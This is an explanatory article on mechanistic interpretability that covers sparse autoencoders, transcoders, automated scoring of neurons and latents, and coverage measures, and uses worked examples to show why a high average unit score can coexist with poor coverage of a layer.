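# Interpretability scores for single units and how much of a language model they explain

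## What are dictionary latents, unit scores and coverage?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by breaking its internal activity into parts a person can understand. In a language model, that activity consists of activations, which are long lists of numbers that the model computes for every token (a word or a piece of one) in the text it reads. Researchers mostly break activations up into either the model's own neurons, which are individual numbers in those lists, or latents, which are the units of a dictionary. A dictionary is a separate network trained to re-express the activations as a sum of learned directions, with only a few in use at a time. Many papers call latents "features".

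A unit score measures how well a short written description predicts when one neuron or latent is active. Coverage measures how much of the model's activations or behaviour a whole set of units accounts for. Researchers commonly use both to judge a dictionary, but they cannot work out one from the other.

### Neurons and superposition

The models in question are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per token, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda write the MLP's step as

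$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

so the MLP reads the current vector and adds its own output to it. A simple MLP multiplies the incoming vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, replaces every negative entry of the longer vector with zero (the ReLU function), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. A neuron is one entry of the longer vector as it stands just before the second multiplication.

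These entries differ from the coordinates of the residual stream because ReLU acts on each entry separately. In the residual stream, one could scramble the coordinates with a matrix, undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with different coordinates. ReLU breaks that symmetry. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the coordinates singled out in this way a privileged basis and mostly reserves the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis may encourage a model to line up meaningful properties of the text with single neurons, but it doesn't force it to. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found one that is polysemantic, meaning that it fires on several unrelated kinds of text: Korean, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue.

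The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space, with the directions nearly at right angles. This causes interference, where the presence of one property makes others seem faintly present too. For example, if five directions are spaced evenly around a plane, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and full activation of one registers as about 31% activation of each neighbour. Interference does little harm if the properties are sparse, because two rare properties seldom occur together and ReLU can remove faint false signals. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five properties in two dimensions, the networks kept only the two most important if all five were common, and represented more if they were rare.

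*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that when a model represents more properties than it has neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic, meaning that they stand for several properties. But a polysemantic neuron is only a hint that hidden directions exist, because training can also produce one without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four inputs, A to D, that never occur together and that each call for a different next token. They compute the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token, averaged over the text. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training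 therefore favours the mixed neuron although nothing is in superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model's concepts are directions, somebody has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for them by learning to copy activations while using only a few units at a time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the standard form:

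$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here x is an activation vector from the language model, h is the list of latent activations (usually much longer than x), and x̂ is the reconstruction. The equation for h is the encoder. Each row of W_E is a pattern that the encoder compares with x, and the corresponding latent is active when the match exceeds a threshold that the bias sets. The equation for x̂ is the decoder. Each column of W_D is the direction for one latent, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, then adds the results and a constant.

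The language model stays frozen throughout. Training adjusts only the SAE, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sparsity term penalizes activity and is the sum of all latent activations times a constant λ. Raising λ reduces the number of active latents but makes the copy less accurate.

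Suppose an activation is x = (3, 4) and three latents write the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two latents can rebuild x exactly with activations of 3 and 4, and the third can do it alone with an activation of 5. Neither solution has any error, but the sparsity term is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single latent, so training favors the single latent. The sparsity term also makes the reconstruction slightly too small. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the third latent's activation is 4.5, because the reduction in the sparsity term outweighs the added error.

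Researchers want a low L0, the average number of latents active on one token. The sum of activations is a proxy for L0 that training can reduce smoothly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) instead use a TopK encoder, which fixes L0 at k by keeping the k largest latents and setting the rest to zero. The loss then needs only its reconstruction term, so the activations avoid the shrinking that λ causes.

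Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a single layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million on the residual stream of GPT-4. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Larger dictionaries generally reconstruct activations better at the same L0, but accurate reconstruction with few active latents doesn't prove that the latents are informative. We would learn nothing from an infinitely wide dictionary that reconstructed perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving every possible activation its own latent.

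### How a transcoder differs

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point in the model. How an MLP turned its input into its output is a separate matter, and transcoders are dictionaries for that purpose. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues accordingly change only the error term of the loss:

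$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where z is the list of the transcoder's latent activations. A trained transcoder can take the MLP's place in the running model, with a few active latents doing roughly what many active neurons did before.

Transcoders make it easier to trace how latents affect one another. When a latent in an early layer's transcoder directly feeds a latent in a later layer's transcoder on the same token, its contribution is its activation times the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction that activates the later latent. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. SAEs on either side of an ordinary MLP give no such fixed number, because the connection between their latents passes through the MLP's neurons and its strength changes from one text to the next. Transcoders are now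 routine tools. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits with one transcoder for every MLP, each with 163,840 latents.

### How researchers score a unit

A dictionary with a hundred thousand latents is too large for anyone to read through, so researchers use language models to describe and score the latents. They adapted the method, with small changes, from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to describe and score all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The vast majority of those descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

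The first step in scoring a unit is to run the model over a large corpus and record how strongly the unit fires on each token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and converted the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They skipped any latent whose activation varied within fewer than 20 fragments. An average unit score therefore covers only units that fire often enough to be scored.

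Next, researchers give a language model some of the passages, with the unit's activations marked, and ask it to describe briefly what the passages have in common. Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 five of the 20 strongest fragments. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, gave 40 shorter passages to Llama 3.1 70B. They found that the strongest examples alone yield concise, specific descriptions that leave out the weaker activations, while examples from the whole range of activation strengths yield descriptions that fit more of the unit's behaviour but are sometimes too broad to mean much.

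A second language model, the judge, then gets the description and a set of new passages with the activations hidden. It predicts where the unit fires, and the researchers compare its predictions with the actual activations. The two main ways of scoring this comparison use different scales.

In simulation scoring, the judge predicts an activation for each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. A perfect match scores 1, and chance is 0 because random guesses are uncorrelated with the true activations. If the judge predicts the same value for every token, usually zero, the correlation is undefined, and Bricken and colleagues give the unit a 0.

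Detection scoring asks for less. The judge answers yes or no for each whole passage, and the score is the share of answers that are right. In the formula of Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, that is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

with M passages, a true answer y and a predicted answer ŷ for each. Chance now depends on the mix of passages. Paulo and colleagues use 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that do not, so a judge that ignores the description gets 50%. They also use a token-level variant, fuzzing, in which the judge checks whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that fire. Karvonen and colleagues test each latent on 14 passages, of which four activate it and ten are random. A coin toss still gets 50% there, but a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 out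 of 14, or 71%, as long as none of the random passages happens to activate the latent. A detection score of 0.75 is thus halfway from guessing to perfection in the balanced test and barely above a fixed answer in the other, and a correlation of 0.75 is something else again.

Both kinds of score can also be too high for a description that is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", for which the description "the word stop" scored well in simulation. That description has perfect recall, since it covers every case in which the unit fires, but poor precision, since it also predicts firing on "bus stop". The false alarms barely lower the score because few random passages contain the word "stop". Adding non-activating passages helps only if some are near misses, and Paulo and colleagues say the choice of non-activating passages for their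 own scores still needs improvement.

The problem is worse when a latent rarely fires, and by their estimate an SAE latent fires in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts. Suppose a description gets a detection score of 0.9 on a balanced sample because the judge is right about 90% of both activating and non-activating passages. In a million contexts, 100 of them activating, the judge would correctly identify 90 and wrongly flag about 100,000 others.

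Finally, these scores concern what makes a unit fire, not how it affects the output. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Its low detection score of 0.6 reflects the description of its inputs and doesn't mean the latent is meaningless.

### Three levels of coverage

After scoring their latents, Bricken and colleagues asked how much of the MLP the latents explain and called it "the question we're least able to answer". The question is hard partly because "how much" has several meanings. Researchers measure coverage of activations, behaviour and concepts.

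At the level of activations, the measure is variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where x̄ is the mean activation and the averages run over many tokens. A dictionary that always outputs the mean gets 0, and a perfect copy gets 1. If the value is 0.8, the remaining 0.2 is the fraction of variance unexplained, which Gao and colleagues report as normalised error. For a transcoder, the MLP's true output takes the place of x. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) puts the same idea in words, as the fraction of variance that the reconstruction preserves. The weakness of the measure is that it weighs each part of an activation by its size. A component that varies little may still decide which word comes next, and a dictionary can drop it at almost no cost.

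To measure how well a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, researchers substitute it for the real activation, run the rest of the model, and see how the predictions change. One measure is the rise in loss. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 before the swap and 0.4 after it, the loss on that token rises by ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22. Papers often convert the average rise into loss recovered, which is the share of the loss increase from deleting the activation that the reconstruction avoids. Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two full sets of next-token probabilities. It detects changes that the average loss can hide. If the correct token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4 at one position and rises from 0.4 to 0.5 at another, the average loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is above zero at both positions.

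Dictionaries that reconstruct a model's activations more accurately also tend to preserve its behaviour better, but the relationship is not exact. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that loss and KL divergence track reconstruction error closely as a dictionary grows with L0 held constant. Yet at the same reconstruction error, TopK dictionaries disturbed the model's predictions less than other designs did.

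Coverage of concepts refers to which of the concepts a model represents have their own latent. No one has a full list of those concepts, so researchers use a partial one. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and kept the best result. Karvonen and colleagues do something similar with 35 tasks, picking the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples. The results depend on which concepts are listed, and Gao and colleagues concede that their list relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural. A latent may also match its concept in most cases but fail to activate in some because a more specific latent activates instead, a problem called absorption.

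The calculations at these levels don't use descriptions, so a dictionary of uninterpretable latents could score well at all of them. Each unit score, by contrast, comes from one latent and one description, so even an average of a thousand scores doesn't measure how much of the activation the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation vector has entries scored about as well per latent as much larger ones, but reconstructed less. This leaves open what a high average over single units shows about the whole set.

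## What did the first dictionary studies find about scores and about coverage?

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic raised the share of neurons that people could interpret, but suspected that they had made the rest of the model harder to understand. Two dictionary studies in the autumn of 2023 both reported that latents scored better than the alternatives, and both separately measured how much the dictionaries missed.

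### Readable neurons in a redesigned model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the MLP so that its neurons compete with one another. In place of ReLU or a similar function, they used the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting disproportionately large shares. SoLU then multiplies each number by its share. The vector (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0) because the two large entries each get a share of nearly ½, and (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A concept represented by one strongly active neuron therefore keeps its strength, while a concept spread over many neurons becomes weaker. This favors moving concepts onto single neurons during training.

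With SoLU alone, the models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers removed this drop in performance by adding layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, after SoLU.

They then compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, taking 60 neurons from each model. Evaluators from the team, who didn't know which model a neuron came from, spent one or two minutes reading roughly 20 passages on which it fired strongly. They called the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons were interpretable with SoLU and about 35% without. At the largest size, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, 42% were interpretable with SoLU and 33% without.

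The normalisation step caused the problem. If SoLU shrinks a concept spread across many neurons and no single neuron is strongly active, normalisation scales the concept back up, and later parts of the model can use it. In an informal check, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after normalisation than before it. Elhage and colleagues suspected that many concepts essential to the model's predictions were hidden in this way and had become harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could get a "false sense that one understands all the features". Counting readable neurons doesn't reveal this problem, because the count can rise while the model relies just as much on concepts that no single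 neuron shows.

The researchers later lost confidence in the count too. In a note added to the paper, they point out that a neuron's strongest examples show only whether it has a single meaning when it fires strongly, so these examples are a poor guide for building models whose neurons each have one meaning.

An Anthropic team with several of the same members then tried a more extreme design, in which neurons typically fired one at a time. Those neurons were still polysemantic, as expected from the four-input example, where a mixed neuron gives the lower loss. The team stopped trying to redesign the model and used dictionaries instead.

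### How the latents scored

Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for the 512 neurons of their one-layer model. To avoid judging units only by their strongest examples, they divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One of the researchers, who couldn't see whether a unit was a latent or a neuron, formed a hypothesis about it and scored how well the samples from each interval fitted that hypothesis.

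The rubric had a maximum of 14 points. Up to five were for how well the strongly activating tokens matched the hypothesis. Up to three each were for the annotator's confidence, the specificity of the hypothesis, and how well it fit the tokens that the unit makes more likely. Scoring by hand is slow, so the sample was only 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, which means that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. The median interval for latents scored 12, well above the 8 that the researchers subjectively regarded as quite interpretable.

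This difference is large, even allowing for a single annotator who belonged to the team. It is weaker evidence of how many of a latent's firings fit its description, because the intervals are divided by activation strength, not by number of firings. The hypotheses also fitted intervals of weak activation less well. If most of a latent's firings are weak, its description can score well across the intervals but fit a smaller share of the firings.

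For a larger sample, the team had Claude 2, Anthropic's language model, write a description of each unit from 49 examples and then predict the unit's activations on 60 new nine-token examples. Thirty of these came from across the unit's range of activation. Another 20 showed its strongest tokens in other contexts, which tests whether the description distinguishes, for example, "the" in machine learning text from "the" in general. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and true activations, and latents again scored significantly higher than neurons.

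These examples contain far more activations than ordinary text does. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted them to reflect how often each kind would occur, many latents' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Latents typically fire on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens, so nearly all the weight went to random passages where they do not fire. With this weighting, even a few false alarms sharply lower a description's score, and a description that almost always predicts zero can score well. The team had good reason not to rely on the reweighted score, but the result shows that the latents' lead over the neurons depends on which passages the test includes.

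Another test measured how well the descriptions predicted the units' effect on the output. In a one-layer model, a latent changes the scores of possible next tokens in a nearly linear way, so researchers can calculate which tokens it makes more likely. Claude had seen the top ten of these tokens when it wrote the description. It then received 50 tokens from just below the top ten and 50 random ones, and used the description to judge which of them the unit should favour. Its accuracy averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The medians were 74% and 53%, so for half of the neurons the description was little or no better than guessing. This evidence is valuable because the dictionary is trained only on the MLP's activations, not on their effect on the output.

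The team also scored latents from a copy of the model with shuffled weights. This kind of control matters because high average scores alone don't guarantee that latents reflect the model's computation, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) later concluded.

All these results leave out 460 of the 4,096 latents, or 11%. Of these, 168 were dead (they never fired on 100 million tokens). The other 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. Bricken and colleagues found almost no interpretable latents among such ultra-rare ones and thought that these rare latents were an artefact of the dictionary's training. Leaving them out made little difference to the latents' average on the token test, which would have dropped from 74% to about 72% if all 292 had scored 50%.

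In other dictionaries the same choice could matter much more. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the experiment on a different one-layer model in *Open Source Replication and Commentary* (2023). A significant fraction of the latents were interpretable, but more than half belonged to a cluster that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all the latents in the cluster had nearly the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired. The direction reappeared when Nanda trained dictionaries from different random starting points. This suggested that it came from the model rather than from the dictionary's training, but Nanda couldn't interpret it. If half of a dictionary scored 50% and the rest 74%, the average would be 62%, so a reader needs to know which latents an average includes.

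### Scores against other kinds of direction

Cunningham and colleagues published their study a month before Bricken's team. They worked mainly on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and compared latents with directions chosen in four other ways: the stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, while ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of values is far from a bell curve. They scored 150 units of each kind by simulation, using five fragments on which the unit fired strongly and five random ones.

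Latents had the highest average scores, but individual scores varied a lot. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, averaging 0.31. One of the higher-scoring descriptions was "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", and the one with the negative score was "actions performed by a subject or object". The latents' lead also shrank in later layers, with ICA doing about as well in layer 4 and latents having almost no advantage in the final layer. The researchers suggest that dictionaries may work less well there, or that late latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the judge was not shown.

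Since strong activations are easy to tell apart from random text, Cunningham and colleagues repeated the scoring on random fragments only. All the scores fell considerably. The latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers, even though the test probably puts them at a disadvantage. Latents rarely fire, and ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, which will seldom include a strong activation.

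This result does not necessarily conflict with the reweighted scores of Bricken's team, which fell much further for latents than for neurons, because Cunningham's team compared latents with the coordinates of the residual stream, which are not strictly neurons. Cunningham's team found those coordinates no more interpretable than random directions, so beating them is a low bar.

The team's results for MLP layers, which do include neurons, were mixed. An earlier post from the same project, *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, had reported that latents beat every baseline tested in one MLP layer. Across all the MLP layers, Cunningham and colleagues found many latents that were more interpretable than the neurons, but also many that never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might be active enough to score, so an average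 score would leave out most of the dictionary.

### How much the dictionaries missed

Bricken and colleagues treated coverage as a separate requirement. They considered a dictionary good if its latents had understandable causes and effects and together accounted for a significant part of what the MLP does. They had hoped to judge dictionaries by a single number and tried the total information needed to describe the activations through the dictionary. But this number generally didn't track how interpretable the latents seemed, and some dictionaries with hundreds of latents active per token did better on it than sparser ones. They used several measures instead, including reading latents by hand and checking the reconstruction error.

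The measure of coverage was loss recovered, and the baseline was the model with the MLP's activations set to zero. The main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss. The largest dictionary had 131,072 latents, 32 times as many as the main one, and recovered 94.5%, which reduced the unrecovered share from 21% to 5.5%.

The team warned that these percentages overstate how well the dictionary works, because the baseline, a model with its MLP deleted, may be especially bad. Suppose the original loss is 3.00, deletion raises it to 4.00, and using the dictionary brings it down to 3.21. The dictionary then recovers 0.79 out of 1.00, or 79%. If a less damaging way of disabling the MLP raised the loss only to 3.50, the same dictionary would recover 0.29 out of 0.50, or 58%. In unpublished trials, the team also found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP could reach similarly high percentages.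 A dictionary may therefore recover most of the loss without reproducing most of what the MLP does.

A second warning was about the long tail of rare concepts. A few common concepts may account for much of the loss, and each further percentage point may require more latents than the last. A concept that matters on one token in a million barely affects the average loss, however important it is on that token. The team kept finding additional, rarer latents with larger dictionaries, which suggests there was more to find even in a model with 512 neurons.

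The 79% of the loss recovered includes the contribution of latents that nobody can describe well and of weak activations that don't fit their descriptions, so it doesn't mean that people understand 79% of the MLP. Bricken and colleagues argued that it still measures something real, since removing individual latents, such as one for Arabic script, changed the model's predictions in the expected way. They suggested that replacing the activations with those predicted from the descriptions could give a better measure. The median rubric score of 12 comes from the smaller dictionary and the 94.5% of the loss recovered from a larger one, so no single dictionary in the study had both.

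Cunningham and colleagues measured the damage as an increase in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. When they replaced the residual stream in only layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the dictionary's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. This means the loss rose by ln(40/25), or 0.47, and the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from 4% to 2.5%. This increase isn't comparable with the 79%, because converting it to loss recovered requires knowing the loss after deletion.

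The researchers also tested how well latents isolate a particular behaviour. They gave the model sentences to complete, such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", and tried to change its answer by copying in latent activations from a sentence with a different name. They needed to change fewer latents than PCA components to bring the predictions equally close to those for the other sentence. But with the sparser dictionaries, which reconstructed activations less accurately, they could not get as close however many latents they changed. A dictionary can therefore locate a behaviour well and still miss part of what produces it.

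### What the researchers claimed

Elhage and colleagues considered SoLU an improvement on balance because it let them interpret neurons where they had previously made almost no progress, such as in the first MLP layer of large models. They did not claim that it reduced the amount that remained hidden.

Bricken and colleagues claimed that the typical latent was interpretable and that the latents explained "a non-trivial portion of the MLP layer". They described measuring how much of the layer people could now understand as an important open question. They were more confident in their public announcement, where they wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". The case for that was stronger for finding interpretable latents than for knowing how much of the layer they cover, since the researchers had also asked for better definitions of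 coverage and more efficient ways to compute it.

Cunningham and colleagues claimed that their latents were more interpretable than those from other methods and helped to locate behaviour within the model, but they acknowledged that their dictionaries didn't capture all the information in a layer. They hoped the work would be a step towards "enumerative safety", which means listing every concept a model uses in order to guarantee that it will not, for example, deceive people. That guarantee requires a complete list. If the dictionary failed to reconstruct the part of the activations that represented deception, the listed latents could all score highly even though the list left deception out.

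## Why can a high average score go with low coverage?

An average unit score counts every scored latent equally, regardless of how much each contributes to the reconstruction. It leaves out the latents that researchers did not choose to score and the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. A dictionary can therefore have a high average even if most of a layer's activity lies in poorly described latents or in the reconstruction error.

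### What the average leaves out

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives an explicit formula for such an average. A judge reads four passages on which a latent fires and four on which it doesn't. The latent's score, $I_f$, is the harmonic mean of the share of active passages that fit the description and the share of inactive passages that don't. A description broad enough to fit all eight passages gets 0. The dictionary's score is then

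$$\text{InterpScore} = \frac{100}{|\mathcal{F}|} \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} I_f$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is a sample of 1,000 latents. Each latent makes up a thousandth of the average, whether it fires on every fifth token or on one in a million.

The average score is distorted because it gives every latent the same weight, although latents contribute very unequally. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and found that in the median one, 3.3% of the latents supply half of the total activation. A random sample of 100 latents would contain about three of these, so they would make up only about 3% of the average. Zhang and Wang also write that such a sample might include only one or two latents from the quarter that contributes most, but this is a mistake, because it would contain about 25.

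The reconstruction error isn't a latent, so nobody describes or scores it. Two dictionaries with equally readable latents therefore get the same average score, even if one leaves 10% of the variance unexplained and the other 40%. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that maximising reconstruction may make latents less interpretable. Across 246 dictionaries from that team's benchmark, Zhang and Wang found that a higher average detection score tended to go with lower loss recovered, a measure of coverage (rank correlation −0.66). Among the smallest dictionaries, with 4,096 latents each, the correlation was −0.88.

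Researchers also tend to filter a dictionary before sampling from it, and two papers use filters that remove rare latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores 200 random latents per dictionary after excluding those that fire on fewer than one token in a million. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) follows Cunningham and colleagues in skipping latents whose activation varies within too few text fragments.

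Other filters remove latents that fire often. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model of biological molecules rather than language, samples 150 latents from between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency. An earlier comparison had used a high-frequency band, where almost no latent was clearly interpretable. The paper explains this choice, but an average over the sample would exclude the most frequent latents.

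### A worked example

Suppose a layer's activations have a variance of 100 units, and a dictionary for that layer has 1,000 latents. Each latent has a description, which scores 0 if it gives no information and 1 if it predicts perfectly. Of the 1,000 latents, 990 fire rarely, score 0.95 each and together account for 30 units of variance. The other 10 fire often, score 0.55 each and together account for 40 units. The remaining 30 units are reconstruction error.

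| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (990 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.55) / 1,000 | 0.946 |
| Average weighted by contribution | (30 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.55) / 70 | 0.72 |
| Weighted average with the error counted as zero | (30 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.55 + 30 × 0) / 100 | 0.505 |
| Share of variance in latents that score above 0.9 | 30 / 100 | 30% |

The plain average hardly depends on the ten frequent latents. If their descriptions scored 0, it would fall only to 0.941, while the weighted average would fall to 0.41. About a third of random samples of 100 latents would contain none of the ten, and the average for those samples would be 0.95.

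Counting the error as zero is the same as multiplying the weighted average by the variance explained, which is 0.7 here. The result, 0.505, doesn't mean people understand half the layer, because a score of 0.55 doesn't mean a description accounts for 55% of the latent's variance.

The example is more lopsided than a typical dictionary. Its ten frequent latents are 1% of the total but supply 57% of the variance the dictionary reproduces. Zhang and Wang examined dictionaries with about 4,000 to 128,000 latents. In these, the ten most frequent latents supply a median of 7.8% of the activation on a token, though in some dictionaries they supply more than 30%. In an extreme case, a single latent supplies up to 60% on average.

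### Why frequent latents can be hard to describe

It's realistic to give frequent latents lower scores. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B. These latents are difficult to interpret from the text that activates them, and researchers had suspected that they were by-products of training. To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the directions of one dictionary's frequent latents from the model's activations and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary learned almost no frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, so the frequent latents seem to reflect something in the model.

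Some latents have a clear function that a description of their inputs would miss. For example, one latent in a late layer fires on 16% of tokens and affects the scores of possible next tokens that begin with R. Of the 100 tokens whose scores it affects most, 98 begin with R.

Other latents seem to stand for different things in different texts. In one passage, a pair of latents distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from press conferences. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent or the other while the model was writing, and asked a judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs that worked best, the judge found the answer unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other passages. If this interpretation is right, no single description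 could score well for such a latent, even though it is informative within each text.

More accurate dictionaries may contain more of these frequently active latents. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) compares three designs: TopK, JumpReLU (which sets a latent to zero unless its activation exceeds a learned threshold) and Gated (which decides whether a latent fires separately from how strongly). Latents active on over 10% of tokens were more common in TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries than in Gated ones, but their share fell almost to zero in the sparsest and least accurate dictionaries. A very sparse dictionary might therefore score well partly because it leaves out information that frequently active latents would represent.

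### What additive shares hide

The worked example treats variance as something that can be divided among latents without overlap. In a real dictionary, if latent i has activation $h_i$ and writes direction $d_i$, the variance of the reconstruction is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{x}) = \sum_i \text{Var}(h_i)\,\|d_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \text{Cov}(h_i, h_j)\; d_i \cdot d_j$$

The first sum gives each latent its own share. The second depends on pairs of latents, and it is zero only if the pairs' contributions add up to zero, as they do when all the directions are at right angles or all the activations are uncorrelated. The error may also be correlated with the reconstruction, and then their variances don't add up to the total either.

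Frequent latents break the assumption most clearly. Sun and colleagues found that these latents tend to come in pairs that write nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Suppose the quantity is +1 on half of all tokens and −1 on the other half, so its variance is 1. One latent has an activation of 1 on the positive tokens and 0 elsewhere, and the other does the reverse. Each has a variance of ¼, so together they account for ½ if we count them separately. The other ½ arises because one is active exactly when the other isn't, and there is no unique way to divide it between them.

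A latent can also account for much of the variance while mattering little to the model's predictions. In one late layer, about 40% of the frequent latents align with directions that make up much of the activation's size but have little direct effect on which token comes next. Some of these help regulate the model's confidence in its predictions. Weighting by variance would give these latents a lot of weight even though their role is fairly limited.

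### Testing whether the largest contributors score worse

Zhang and Wang divide up activation instead of variance. They define a latent's dominance on a token as its share of the total latent activation,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of latent i, and they average this over tokens. If three latents have activations of 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. These shares always add up to 100%, however large the reconstruction error is, so weighting by dominance corrects for unequal contributions but not for low coverage. Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation. This goes further than the definition, which measures activity within the dictionary and not its effect on the model.

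They ranked the latents of each dictionary by dominance, split them into four equal groups and sampled 20 from each. A language model, Mistral-7B, described each latent from the 20 passages on which it fired most strongly. The prompt asked for at most 15 words, but the descriptions averaged about 23. The model then used the description to rank three new examples by how strongly the latent fired. One came from the strongest remaining passages, one from somewhat weaker ones and one from the weakest. A latent's score is the share of 20 such questions in which the model got the whole order right. Random guessing would get one in six right, or 16.7%.

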